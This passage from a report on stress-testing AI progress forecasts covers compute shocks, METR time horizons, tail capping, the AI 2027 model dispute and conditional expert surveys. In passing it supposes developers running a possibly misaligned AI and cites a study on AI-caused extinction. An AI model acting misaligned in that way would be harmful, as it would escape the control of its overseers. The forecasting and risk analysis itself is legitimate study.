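The next step is to find events that could push progress past the boundary. Whitfill and colleagues' rule that horizons grow in proportion to compute gives a first estimate. It is probably too pessimistic, because it leaves out the increasing help that AI systems give to research.

If investors lose faith in AI, companies order fewer chips, but the chips they already own keep working. "Investment falls by half" can mean that companies buy half of what they planned or half of what they bought last year, and the results are very different. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing capacity, growing 3.3-fold a year. Companies bought about 70 units last year and plan to buy 230 this year. If they buy half of what they planned, capacity still grows 2.15-fold and the rule gives a doubling time of 204 days, so the conclusion still holds. If they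 buy half of what they bought last year, capacity grows only 1.35-fold and the doubling time rises to about 520 days.

A year of that second slump, followed by a full recovery, would delay the milestone by about nine months. The slump would have to last about 20 months to push the milestone past 2029. Downturns have lasted that long before. The Nasdaq share index took 31 months to fall from its dot-com peak in March 2000 to its low in October 2002.

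Published exercises on an AI crash mostly concern the wider economy. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate correction in AI share prices, with tighter financial conditions, would lower global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. The OECD's larger figure, mentioned earlier, includes higher energy prices. To use either figure in an AI forecast, the analyst has to estimate how a fall in share prices would affect chip orders. That effect could vary a lot between a company that pays for data centres out of profits and one that borrows.

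A war or blockade around Taiwan would disrupt supply from TSMC, which makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. A replacement factory takes four to five years to build, so lost supply would return much more slowly than lost confidence. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world output, and a blockade about 5 percent.

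How far a halt in compute growth would delay AI progress depends largely on whether algorithms keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for slightly less than half of the horizon's growth. If algorithms kept improving at the old pace while compute stopped growing in January 2027, the doubling time would rise to about 270 days and the milestone would slip to July 2030. If compute stopped growing after mid-July 2027 instead, the milestone would still arrive before 2030. Under the full proportional rule, the delay would be far longer, because algorithmic progress would eventually stop too as researchers would have no additional compute for experiments.

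Supervisors advise banks to include only mitigating developments that fit the scenario, and the same rule helps in stress tests of AI forecasts. A surviving developer could rent chips cheaply from bankrupt rivals in an investment slump, but not in a Taiwan blockade, when chips would be scarce and expensive. In either scenario, developers could still move chips from serving customers to research.

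### Algorithms, real work and faster progress

The opposite shock is an end to algorithmic gains while compute keeps growing. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind CFG's scenarios, includes capability plateaus among the futures it explores. If algorithms stopped improving in January 2027, the doubling time would rise to about 255 days and the one-year horizon would arrive in May 2030. Algorithmic progress would have to fall by about 86 percent to overturn the conclusion. A fall that large needs an explanation, such as most recent gains having come from one training method that no longer yields improvements. Such a fall is harder to believe if researchers also have more compute and more help from AI every year.

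A third possibility is that benchmark scores keep rising but AI improves less at ordinary office work. Developers can train on tasks that a computer can grade, while real assignments are often vague and depend on information that nobody wrote down. This shock doesn't affect the one-year conclusion, because METR's horizon is itself a test result. It does affect a conclusion such as "AI will do year-long office projects before 2030". Naam's 33- to 41-fold gap between extrapolated horizons and those on real work was for 80 percent success. If it applied here and stayed constant, AI would need 5.0 to 5.4 extra doublings, which would move the date to July or August 2030. If the gap instead widened, as Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest, the growth rate on real work would also be lower.

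Faster progress can't overturn a claim that something will happen before 2030, so testing the effect of faster progress requires a different conclusion. A regulator might assume that the one-year horizon will not arrive before 2028. If the horizon is 69 hours in January 2027, a doubling time of 75 days would make that assumption fail, compared with 88.6 days on the trend since 2024. The assumption also fails if the first doubling takes the usual 131 days and each later one takes 30 percent less time than the one before. AI that speeds up its own research could produce this pattern, although such acceleration can't continue without limit. The regulator's assumption has less room for error than the original conclusion, which would still hold after a 15-month pause.

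### Testing a policy instead of a forecast

All of these tests check whether a forecast still holds. A policy test checks whether a plan would still work, which a correct forecast doesn't guarantee. A government might correctly forecast when AI will automate office work and still choose a retraining programme that takes too long. The severity of a scenario also depends on the plan. Fast progress is the harsh case for a safety rule that needs three years to pass, but a region that has borrowed to build data centres is more at risk from slow progress.

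The UK's Government Office for Science recommends a simple version of this, in which officials check whether a policy would meet its aims in each of a set of scenarios and change it where it would not. In the 2030 scenarios described earlier, for example, a rule that relies on controlling a few large developers might work if models are closed but fail in Open Frontier, where anyone can download a capable model.

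The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* sets a more demanding test, in which the person proposing a policy has to write a plausible scenario where it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether everyone is acting on their incentives. The group thinks many proposals fail this test. "Beat China in an AGI race", for example, leaves out what the winner would do with a lead of perhaps a year. Retraining has helped after earlier waves of automation, but if AI can do all knowledge work, displaced workers need jobs that AI won't soon take as well. Stricter liability for developers may prevent some risky product launches, but in the AI 2027 story it doesn't resolve the choice between running a possibly misaligned AI and being overtaken by a rival two months behind.

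The group wanted its next scenario to include a US-China agreement to pause development before either country had a superhuman coder. While writing, it realised that such an agreement would be much harder without ways to verify compliance, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. It added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story to develop that technology, and moved such a programme up its list of real policy priorities.

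The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing a scenario in which a policy works is a low bar, because the proposer can choose favorable conditions. The test becomes severe through follow-up questions such as "What if alignment is much harder than expected?" or "What if China has time to build its own chip supply?" The group also warns that writing a detailed story can make its author too confident in it, and recommends policies that would work in many plausible worlds. One reader objected to the incentive test because leaders sometimes act on pride or whim, so a thorough test would include at least one such decision.

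### Isn't the choice of severity arbitrary?

The choice of severity is partly arbitrary. Nothing in economics makes 10 percent unemployment the right peak rather than 9 or 12. A convention is still useful if it stays fixed, because it lets supervisors compare banks. It also stops analysts from choosing the severity after seeing which values preserve a conclusion they favour. AI forecasters have no such convention, so they should at least write down the shocks before running the tests.

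However, fixed rules can make a stress test easier to game. When the Fed proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on its scenarios, Governor Michael Barr warned in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks would game the test and that it would give "illusory comfort". The Fed adopted largely similar rules in September 2026. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that Barr opposed them again, and that the Fed expects the rules and a new averaging of results to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing the total much. Similarly, someone proposing an AI policy who knows the scenarios in advance can write a plan that fits them and little else. To reduce this risk, someone else can choose some of the shocks, or the proposer can test the plan against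 several and count only the worst result. The Fed now takes the second approach for banks with large trading businesses, which face two market shocks a year.

A reverse stress test avoids most of the problem because it reports a breaking point and lets readers judge how likely it is to be reached. Readers can use the figure of 20 months whether or not they expect a long investment slump. But the analyst still chooses which assumptions to change, and "the smallest change that overturns the conclusion" has no clear meaning when the changes are in different units. A doubling time 75 percent longer than the baseline and a 16-month pause would each overturn the one-year conclusion, but deciding which is the smaller change requires at least a rough idea of how likely each is.

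## What does capping the tail show?

Many AI forecasts include a few outcomes so extreme that hardly anyone would plan for them, such as a milestone that arrives in 2300 or a time horizon of a thousand years by 2030. These outcomes lie in the tails, or thin ends, of the distribution, but they can dominate an average. A capped-tail variant of the forecast limits them to show how much of a result depends on them.

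Very late dates can pull the average date far into the future, while early ones barely move it. For the average time horizon, the fastest runs have the most effect. A slow run leaves the horizon about where it is, but a fast one might multiply it by a billion. If one run in a thousand does this, the average horizon is at least a million times today's.

### Discarding, replacing and limiting

Suppose five runs of a model put a milestone 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 years away, and the analyst doesn't believe the wait will exceed 20 years. The analyst can discard the last run, which statisticians call truncation, or count it as 20 years, which they call winsorizing.

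| Treatment of the 90-year run | Mean | Median | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 20 years | 3 years | 60% |
| Discard it | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 75% |
| Count it as 20 years | 6 years | 3 years | 60% |

Counting the run as 20 years doesn't change the median or any other percentile below the cap. Discarding it does, because the remaining runs then share all of the probability. This is conditioning, so the 75 percent is the chance of arrival within three years given arrival within 20. Discarding slow runs also changes the distribution of inputs, since the remaining runs are more likely to have fast compute growth, for example. An analyst who drops slow runs as outliers and then presents the median as an overall forecast has left out a condition.

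Replacement also works for runs where the milestone never comes. These runs have no date to average, but the analyst can count them as "20 years or more".

The remaining option is to cap a rate inside the model, for example by keeping the doubling time at one month or more. This changes what happens during a run, so it can move the median and any other percentile. It's often the easiest cap to defend, because a limit on a rate can have a physical or organisational cause, while a cutoff such as "no dates after 2046" rarely does.

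### When each doubling is shorter than the last

One of the stress tests above started with a doubling time of 131 days and made each later doubling 30 percent shorter. If the first doubling takes d and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds d/(1 − r), and infinitely many doublings fit within that limit. In the stress test, r was 0.7 and the limit was 437 days, so a run that starts in January 2027 reaches an infinite time horizon in March 2028. With r = 0.9, the limit is ten times the length of the first doubling.

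AI 2027's original timelines model used r = 0.9 in the runs with accelerating growth, which had a weight of about 45 percent. The 80% horizon started at 15 minutes in 2025 and the first doubling took 4.5 months, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months. One forecaster chose a month and a half of work as the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and Lifland chose ten years. The table shows how long it would take to reach each horizon without the extra speed-up the model added for AI's help with research. The three-month floor in the last column is invented.

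| Start and target | Doublings | Constant 4.5 months | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% shorter, but at least 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months | 33 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months | 52 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months | 160 months |

Reaching a time horizon of ten years takes 28 months longer than reaching one of a month and a half if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight months longer if each doubling is faster than the last. In the second case, the forecasters' disagreement hardly matters.

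The three-month floor delays the ten-year horizon by about 15 months. A one-month floor would also remove the infinite horizon at month 45, but it would delay the ten-year horizon by only a few days. The infinite horizon therefore had almost no influence on the date of a superhuman coder in these runs. That date depended on whether doubling times would shrink from 4.5 months to about one.

### The dispute over AI 2027's timelines model

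In June 2025 a computational physicist, writing under a pseudonym, published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whatever its starting point. In the last row of the table, a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the ten-year horizon by only eight months.

The physicist also complained that the model fixed r at 0.9, with no uncertainty, although the results depend heavily on its value. With r = 0.95, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45. Past data couldn't determine how the horizon would grow. The physicist fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

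The AI Futures Project replied that the starting horizon and the doubling time are linked. If doublings get easier because AI has become more capable, then a much less capable AI should have a much longer doubling time, which moves the whole curve later. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, which changes the starting horizon but not the doubling time.

The group gave two reasons for expecting doublings to get shorter. The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Long projects also depend on skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long project to another, so going from one year to two may be easier than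 going from one minute to two.

Both arguments are reasonable, but neither establishes the value of r or when the shortening begins. Lifland guessed, from personal experience of coding, that the shortening becomes substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. If so, a constant r of 0.9 from 15 minutes onwards starts shortening the doublings too soon. The group still concluded that it should have given accelerating growth more weight than 45 percent.

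The group did concede several mistakes, including a bug in how it calculated AI's help with research, and paid the physicist $500. Fixing the mistakes the physicist had found moved the median by about nine months. All the corrections together, including those prompted by another critic and a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. They lowered the estimated chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent.

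The group's replacement model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. It still made each doubling smaller than the last, but measured doublings in effective compute instead of months, with a median r of 0.92. It also treated r as uncertain, which answers one of the physicist's objections, but the results remain very sensitive to r. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing r alone could move the date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

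Measured doubling times have shortened since 2025. That fits both the accelerating curve and a single switch to a faster, steady trend.

### A median of 17 months and an infinite mean

Late dates can be just as troublesome, even in a model of explosive progress. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start from the equation

dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β

A is the quality of AI software, and AI does all the research. As in the compute model above, λ sets how much extra research effort helps and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. If ε is positive, A becomes infinite after a finite time T, which Li and colleagues call an explosion:

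T = 1/(ε · g)

Here g is the current growth rate of A. They assume that software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, so g is ln 2 divided by 4.5, or 0.154 per month. With ε at 0.39, each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the last, and T is about 17 months.

But nobody knows ε, and T becomes enormous when ε is close to zero. T is longer than t only if ε lies between zero and 1/(gt). When t is large this range is very narrow, and the chance that ε falls inside it is proportional to its width. Given that an explosion happens at all,

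P(T > t) ≈ k/t

Li and colleagues took a published 90 percent interval for λ/β, from 0.727 to 2.094, and fitted a distribution to it. The fitted distribution gives a 26 percent chance of no explosion. If an explosion does occur, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15.0 percent chance of more than five years and a 7.4 percent chance of more than ten. The constant k is 8.67 months.

The mean of a wait is the area under the curve P(T > t). If the analyst counts every wait longer than C as C, the mean is the area up to C:

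E[min(T, C)] = ∫₀ᶜ P(T > t) dt

In the tail, the area between C and 2C is k · ln 2, or about 6 months, however large C is. Each doubling of the cap therefore adds about 6 months to the mean, so the uncapped mean is infinite even though every wait is finite. The figures below follow from the same distribution.

| Cap | Mean, longer waits counted as the cap | Mean, longer waits discarded | Median, longer waits discarded |
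|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25 months | 19 months | 14.6 months |
| 10 years | 31 months | 24 months | 15.9 months |
| 20 years | 37 months | 30 months | 16.6 months |
| 40 years | 43 months | 35 months | 17.0 months |
| None | infinite | infinite | 17.3 months |

Capping the long waits leaves the median at 17.3 months. The average wait of 31 months depends mostly on the ten-year cap, so a report shouldn't give it alone. The median needs no cap. Discarding waits longer than ten years amounts to assuming that ε can't lie between 0 and 0.054, and it's hard to think of evidence for that.

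The mean is infinite entirely because we don't know whether the feedback is just strong enough to sustain itself, not because of bad luck in research. In the full model, Li and colleagues let discoveries arrive at random times. For a known ε, the chance of a very long wait then falls exponentially, which keeps the mean finite.

Progress is fast even in runs with a long wait for the explosion. Without the random timing, software quality in these runs doubles at least every 4.5 months, so it grows more than a hundred-million-fold in ten years. The wait for nine doublings is therefore never longer than 40.5 months, and its mean is finite without a cap. Choosing a finite milestone like this is often better than arguing about where to cap the wait for an explosion.

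Li and colleagues also model a fixed delay before improved AI can be deployed to help with research. Any such delay, however short, prevents the explosion in their model. With a delay of three months and λ/β at about 1.39, the number of doublings achieved so far eventually doubles about every six months. That is still extremely fast, but A is finite on every date. They present all of these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. The infinity seems to be a feature of the idealised equation.

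### Fat tails in climate economics

Climate economists had a similar argument over an infinite average. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman pointed out that limited data leave a fat tail of possible warming, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls only slowly. In his model, as warming destroys most of what people consume, the harm grows faster than the probability falls, so the expected loss is infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem. Under a standard cost-benefit analysis, society should then give up almost everything to avoid the risk. Weitzman recognised that an analyst could cap the loss, but he expected the answer to depend heavily on the cap.

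In *Bounded Uncertainty and Climate Change Economics* (2010), Christopher Costello, Michael Neubert, Stephen Polasky and Andrew Solow set an upper limit on future warming and calculated how much society should be willing to pay to avoid climate change. The amount was finite even with a high limit, and it changed little over a wide range of limits.

Both results follow from how much a slightly higher cap adds to the expected loss. If L(x) is the loss from an outcome x, and C is the cap, then

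change in expected loss per unit of cap = L′(C) · P(x > C)

L′(C) is the extra loss from going one unit past C. If the product of L′(C) and the probability of exceeding C soon becomes small, as it did over the limits that Costello and colleagues tried, the exact cap hardly matters. If the product keeps growing, as in Weitzman's model, the cap determines the answer. The average wait for an explosion is between these two cases. L′ is 1 and the probability is k/C, so the product falls as the cap rises, but so slowly that the mean keeps growing without limit.

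An analyst without a formula can double the cap and run the model again. Costello and colleagues' reply to Weitzman worked because they varied the cap and reported what happened, and a single run with one high cap would not have answered him.

### Ceilings on capability

Another way to rule out extreme growth is to limit the level that AI can reach. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025:

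h = γ · σ(a · t + b)

Here h is the horizon, t is the release date, σ is the logistic function, and γ is the ceiling. The curve starts out almost exponential, is steepest at half the ceiling (the inflection point), and then flattens. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, when the best models had horizons of about two hours, so the ceiling would be about four hours.

The paper is dated February 9, 2026. On February 20, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results, and after a correction in March its estimate was 12 hours. According to Lee, that was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Some of the gap between the Opus 4.6 estimate and the ceiling comes from METR's new task set, which had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, but raising the ceiling in the same proportion brings it only to about six hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5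 hours, so that result alone doesn't quite rule out a six-hour ceiling. In May, METR estimated more than 16 hours for an early Claude Mythos Preview, so even the raised ceiling was almost certainly too low.

Ge and colleagues also built a model that multiplies one S-curve for base models by another for reasoning, the training that teaches models to work through a problem step by step. The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Extended from o3's 110 minutes, the original trend would have reached about eight hours by July, so Mythos Preview had exceeded this forecast as well.

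The S-curve had looked convincing because its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But this error is measured in the horizon itself, so a few recent models with long horizons dominate it. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling from two seconds to four the same weight as one from two hours to four. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they offered the plateau as a plausible alternative.

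A more basic difficulty in estimating a ceiling in advance is that an S-curve stays close to its initial exponential while the horizon is far below the ceiling. It falls short of the exponential by a fraction h/γ, the horizon divided by the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling the shortfall is only 10 percent, while METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13. A horizon of 12 hours could belong to a curve with a ceiling of 120 hours or 12,000, and the data would look almost the same. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting such curves, since small changes in the data lead to very different ceilings.

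A test with too few long tasks can also create a ceiling. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. An analyst who entered 16 hours for every model above that level would be winsorizing the data and would find a plateau caused by the shortage of long tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities that are becoming harder to measure but show no sign of a halt.

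Every exponential trend eventually ends. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts this but gives examples of forecasts that predicted the end too early. UN demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the same of solar installations, but both trends continued. The article argues that anyone who claims a ceiling should explain what causes it. Airspeed records, for instance, stopped at about 3,500 km/h because that was near the limit of the engines in use and no government wanted to pay for something faster.

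It suggests that people with no mechanism to offer assume a trend will last about as long again as it already has. AI's rapid scaling began around 2019, so the rule gives it about seven more years, with a 22 percent chance that it ends within two. Under this rule, the chance that the trend lasts at least s more years is 7/(7 + s). The median is seven years, but the mean is infinite because the tail again falls like 1/s. The rule is therefore a weak basis for any particular ceiling, but it does estimate the chance that the trend ends soon.

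### What to report with a cap

An analyst who uses a cap should state its value, the reason for it and the result without it. For example, an analyst might write: "The doubling time never falls below three months, because developers need that long to train and test a new model. The ten-year horizon arrives after 52 months, or 37 without this limit." Readers who think developers could do it in one month can then see that the limit affects the date and that their own estimate should be earlier.

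The reason for a cap can also come from the decision at hand. A pension fund that plans 30 years ahead can count every later date as 30 years, since its choices would be the same. This justifies replacing late dates but not discarding them, because the fund still needs to know how likely they are. A better-looking chart or an infinite average does not justify any particular cap. If the uncapped mean is infinite, the analyst should say so, give the median, and show the capped mean for at least two caps.

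## How are conditional forecasts obtained from people?

Researchers obtain conditional forecasts from people by asking them to suppose that a condition holds and then forecast as usual. They ask people because a model can give conditional forecasts only about things in its equations, and no agreed equation relates "AI can run a laboratory" to the share of adults in work. People's answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded, and many can never be checked.

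### What economists expect from rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected conditional forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. It described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030, defined by what AI systems could do, regardless of whether anyone was using them. A capability counted only if AI could do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

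| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs AI can do | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | All, at least as well as any human |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new ideas | Quick but incremental advances | Years of work done in months or days |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
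| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent. Respondents forecast the economy as they really expected it to develop, and then again on the supposition of each level of progress. These are the economists' medians:

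| Result | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Labour's share of income, 2050 | 50.0% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

For 2045–2049, economists expected growth of 2.5 percent a year overall and 3.5 percent after rapid progress. The AI specialists expected 5.3 percent after rapid progress. Economists also thought that rapid progress would reduce the share of adults working or looking for work to 55.0 percent by 2050, compared with their overall forecast of 58.3 percent and about 62 percent now.

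These effects are modest for AI that outperforms every freelance programmer. By comparison, Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has growth of 15.4 percent at the start of 2030. Economists wrote that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips would hold growth back. The survey's design may also have kept the forecasts low. The first growth period ends at the start of 2030, almost a year before the date set in the descriptions. Karger and colleagues also suspect that the charts of past data beside each question kept people's forecasts too close to past trends.

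The forecasts also depend on who answers the survey. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished it, and the economists among them were younger and more often European than the economists invited. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, which lowered the growth forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid AI progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent.

They estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs in the rapid scenario, based on the difference in participation between rapid and slow progress. A footnote warns that this is not a clean causal effect, because a world with rapid progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways too. Respondents were forecasting what would happen if progress turned out to be rapid, which is different from forecasting the effect of speeding it up.

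### Do the answers add up?

A person's overall forecast has to be the average of their conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each condition is. For expected growth Y and a probability p of rapid progress,

E[Y] = p · E[Y | rapid] + (1 − p) · E[Y | not rapid]

With the economists' figures for 2045–2049, 2.5 = 0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × E[Y | not rapid], so growth without rapid progress would be about 2.3 percent, which seems reasonable. If economists had forecast 20 percent growth after rapid progress and still 2.5 percent overall, the economy would have had to shrink slightly on average without rapid progress, and something would have been wrong with the answers. The figures for 2025–2029 are also consistent, since the three conditional forecasts average 2.47 percent and the overall forecast is 2.5 percent.

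The rule is exact for averages but only approximate for medians. For work hours assisted by AI in 2030, the economists' conditional medians average 12.6 percent, while their overall median is 10.1. This doesn't prove that anyone contradicted themselves. Suppose three people all expect 2 percent growth without rapid progress:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|
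| First person | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Second person | 40% | 6% | 3.6% |
| Third person | 90% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Median of the column | 40% | 6% | 2.9% |

Each person's answers are consistent, but putting the medians of the first two columns into the formula gives 3.6 percent instead of 2.9. It's therefore better to check each respondent separately, as Karger and colleagues did. They contacted people whose answers were inconsistent and let them revise their answers.

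A person's conditional and overall ranges can be inconsistent even when their central forecasts agree. For example, someone might give an overall forecast with a standard deviation of 1 point, a 40 percent chance of rapid progress, and a forecast for that case with a standard deviation of 2 points. Rapid progress alone would then contribute 0.4 × 2², or 1.6, to a total variance that should be 1. Karger and colleagues had to drop answers like this from one of their analyses. For growth in 2025–2029, they dropped 7 percent of economists' answers and 38 percent of the public's, according to an appendix. Some of these inconsistencies may come from the curves that the researchers fitted to the answers, but the difference between the groups suggests that conditional ranges are hard for people without practice.

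### Do forecasters disagree about speed or about effects?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Conditional forecasts make it possible to test this. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029 and divided the variance into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
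|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the level of progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the level of progress | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects therefore contributes about fifty times as much to the variance as disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The pattern is similar for employment and inequality, and in the other groups. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 40 percent of the variance in the economists' forecasts.

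The last figure in the table is so small because these economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. Half of them put the probability of rapid progress between 7 and 20 percent, and moving from one end of that range to the other changes the overall forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. Among people who all expected 15 percent growth after rapid progress, the same spread of probabilities would change the overall forecast far more. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the public argument between AI executives and sceptical economists, whose views on speed are further apart.

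The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as one case, because respondents gave full ranges only for rapid progress and overall. Economists disagreed most about the probability of slow progress, which the middle half put at 17 to 60 percent, and the calculation counts any resulting difference in growth as disagreement about effects. But the growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points. By a rough estimate, correcting for this would move one or two percentage points from the second row of the table to the last, and disagreement about effects would still be several times larger.

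Another weakness Karger and colleagues discuss is that two people can picture different worlds when they read the same description. One may imagine AI that barely meets the description of rapid progress, while the other imagines far more capable AI. Their different growth forecasts would then look like a disagreement about economics. The researchers judge this to be a minor problem based on the written explanations, since people who departed from the text mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots.

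### The dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The three descriptions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of more than 300 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. Several coauthors on Karger and colleagues' paper work at the institute. In November 2025, the institute published the panel's first results and announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the experts had not said this.

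Panelists were asked which description would best match the world. A world in which AI writes superb software but can't write a good novel or unload a dishwasher might match the "rapid" description best without fully meeting it. One of the panel report's authors accepted this point and agreed to add "best matching" to the results.

Bouchard's main complaint was that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress, including household robots, and that there was no option for less. Someone who expects AI to stagnate has to choose the same answer as someone who expects exactly what the slow scenario describes. Labelling such an ambitious scenario "slow" might also raise people's expectations. The institute's researcher replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, that more options would have made a long survey longer, and that other questions covered the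 extremes. Judging by METR's 12-hour estimate for February 2026, those panelists were nearly right, at least about software. But the researcher didn't address the effect of the label. To measure it, the institute would have to give some respondents a version with a lower bottom option and compare the answers.

The most damaging objection was that the institute had reported the survey's answers as probabilities, when the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description in 2030. Suppose an expert sees a 20 percent chance of rapid progress, and thinks 90 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10 percent if it didn't. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26 percent, while the most likely share is 10 percent. An expert could reasonably give either number, or misread the question and answer 20. In December 2025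 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid".

The institute asked about votes because anyone will be able to count them in 2030, when people may still be arguing about whether progress was rapid. This lets it reward accurate answers. Karger and colleagues kept that advantage and removed the ambiguity by asking for the probability that each description would be the panel's most common choice. The answers are therefore probabilities, though still about the panel's verdict. The researchers also told respondents the earlier panel's average answers (29.8, 47.9 and 22.3 percent), which may have drawn some answers towards those numbers.

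In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent probability, twice the median in the main survey. The forecasts of growth given rapid progress were similar, at 3.0 and 3.3 percent. The two samples contain different people, so the higher probability may not mean that economists changed their minds. If they did, a reader could keep the growth forecasts and update only the probabilities, which would show a practical advantage of asking conditional questions.

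### Which conditions are worth asking about?

Respondents have limited patience, so researchers need to choose conditions that matter. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a method for choosing them and tried it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability of extinction, named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would substantially change that probability, and then estimated the probability of extinction if those events happened. The method is named after the diagram of these events, which branch towards the final outcome.

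The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions and ranked them by how much of the uncertainty about extinction each answer would remove on average. One simple way to calculate such a share, for a final outcome U and a condition C, is

[P(C) · (P(U | C) − P(U))² + P(not C) · (P(U | not C) − P(U))²] / [P(U) · (1 − P(U))]

This is the Sobol index S from the earlier discussion of linked assumptions, applied to a yes-or-no question. Suppose U has a 10 percent chance of happening. A condition has a 20 percent chance of being met, and U's chance rises to 30 percent if it is met and falls to 5 percent if it isn't. Learning whether the condition is met removes 11 percent of the uncertainty about U. A much more shocking event would raise U's chance to 60 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of happening, so learning whether it happens removes less than 3 percent.

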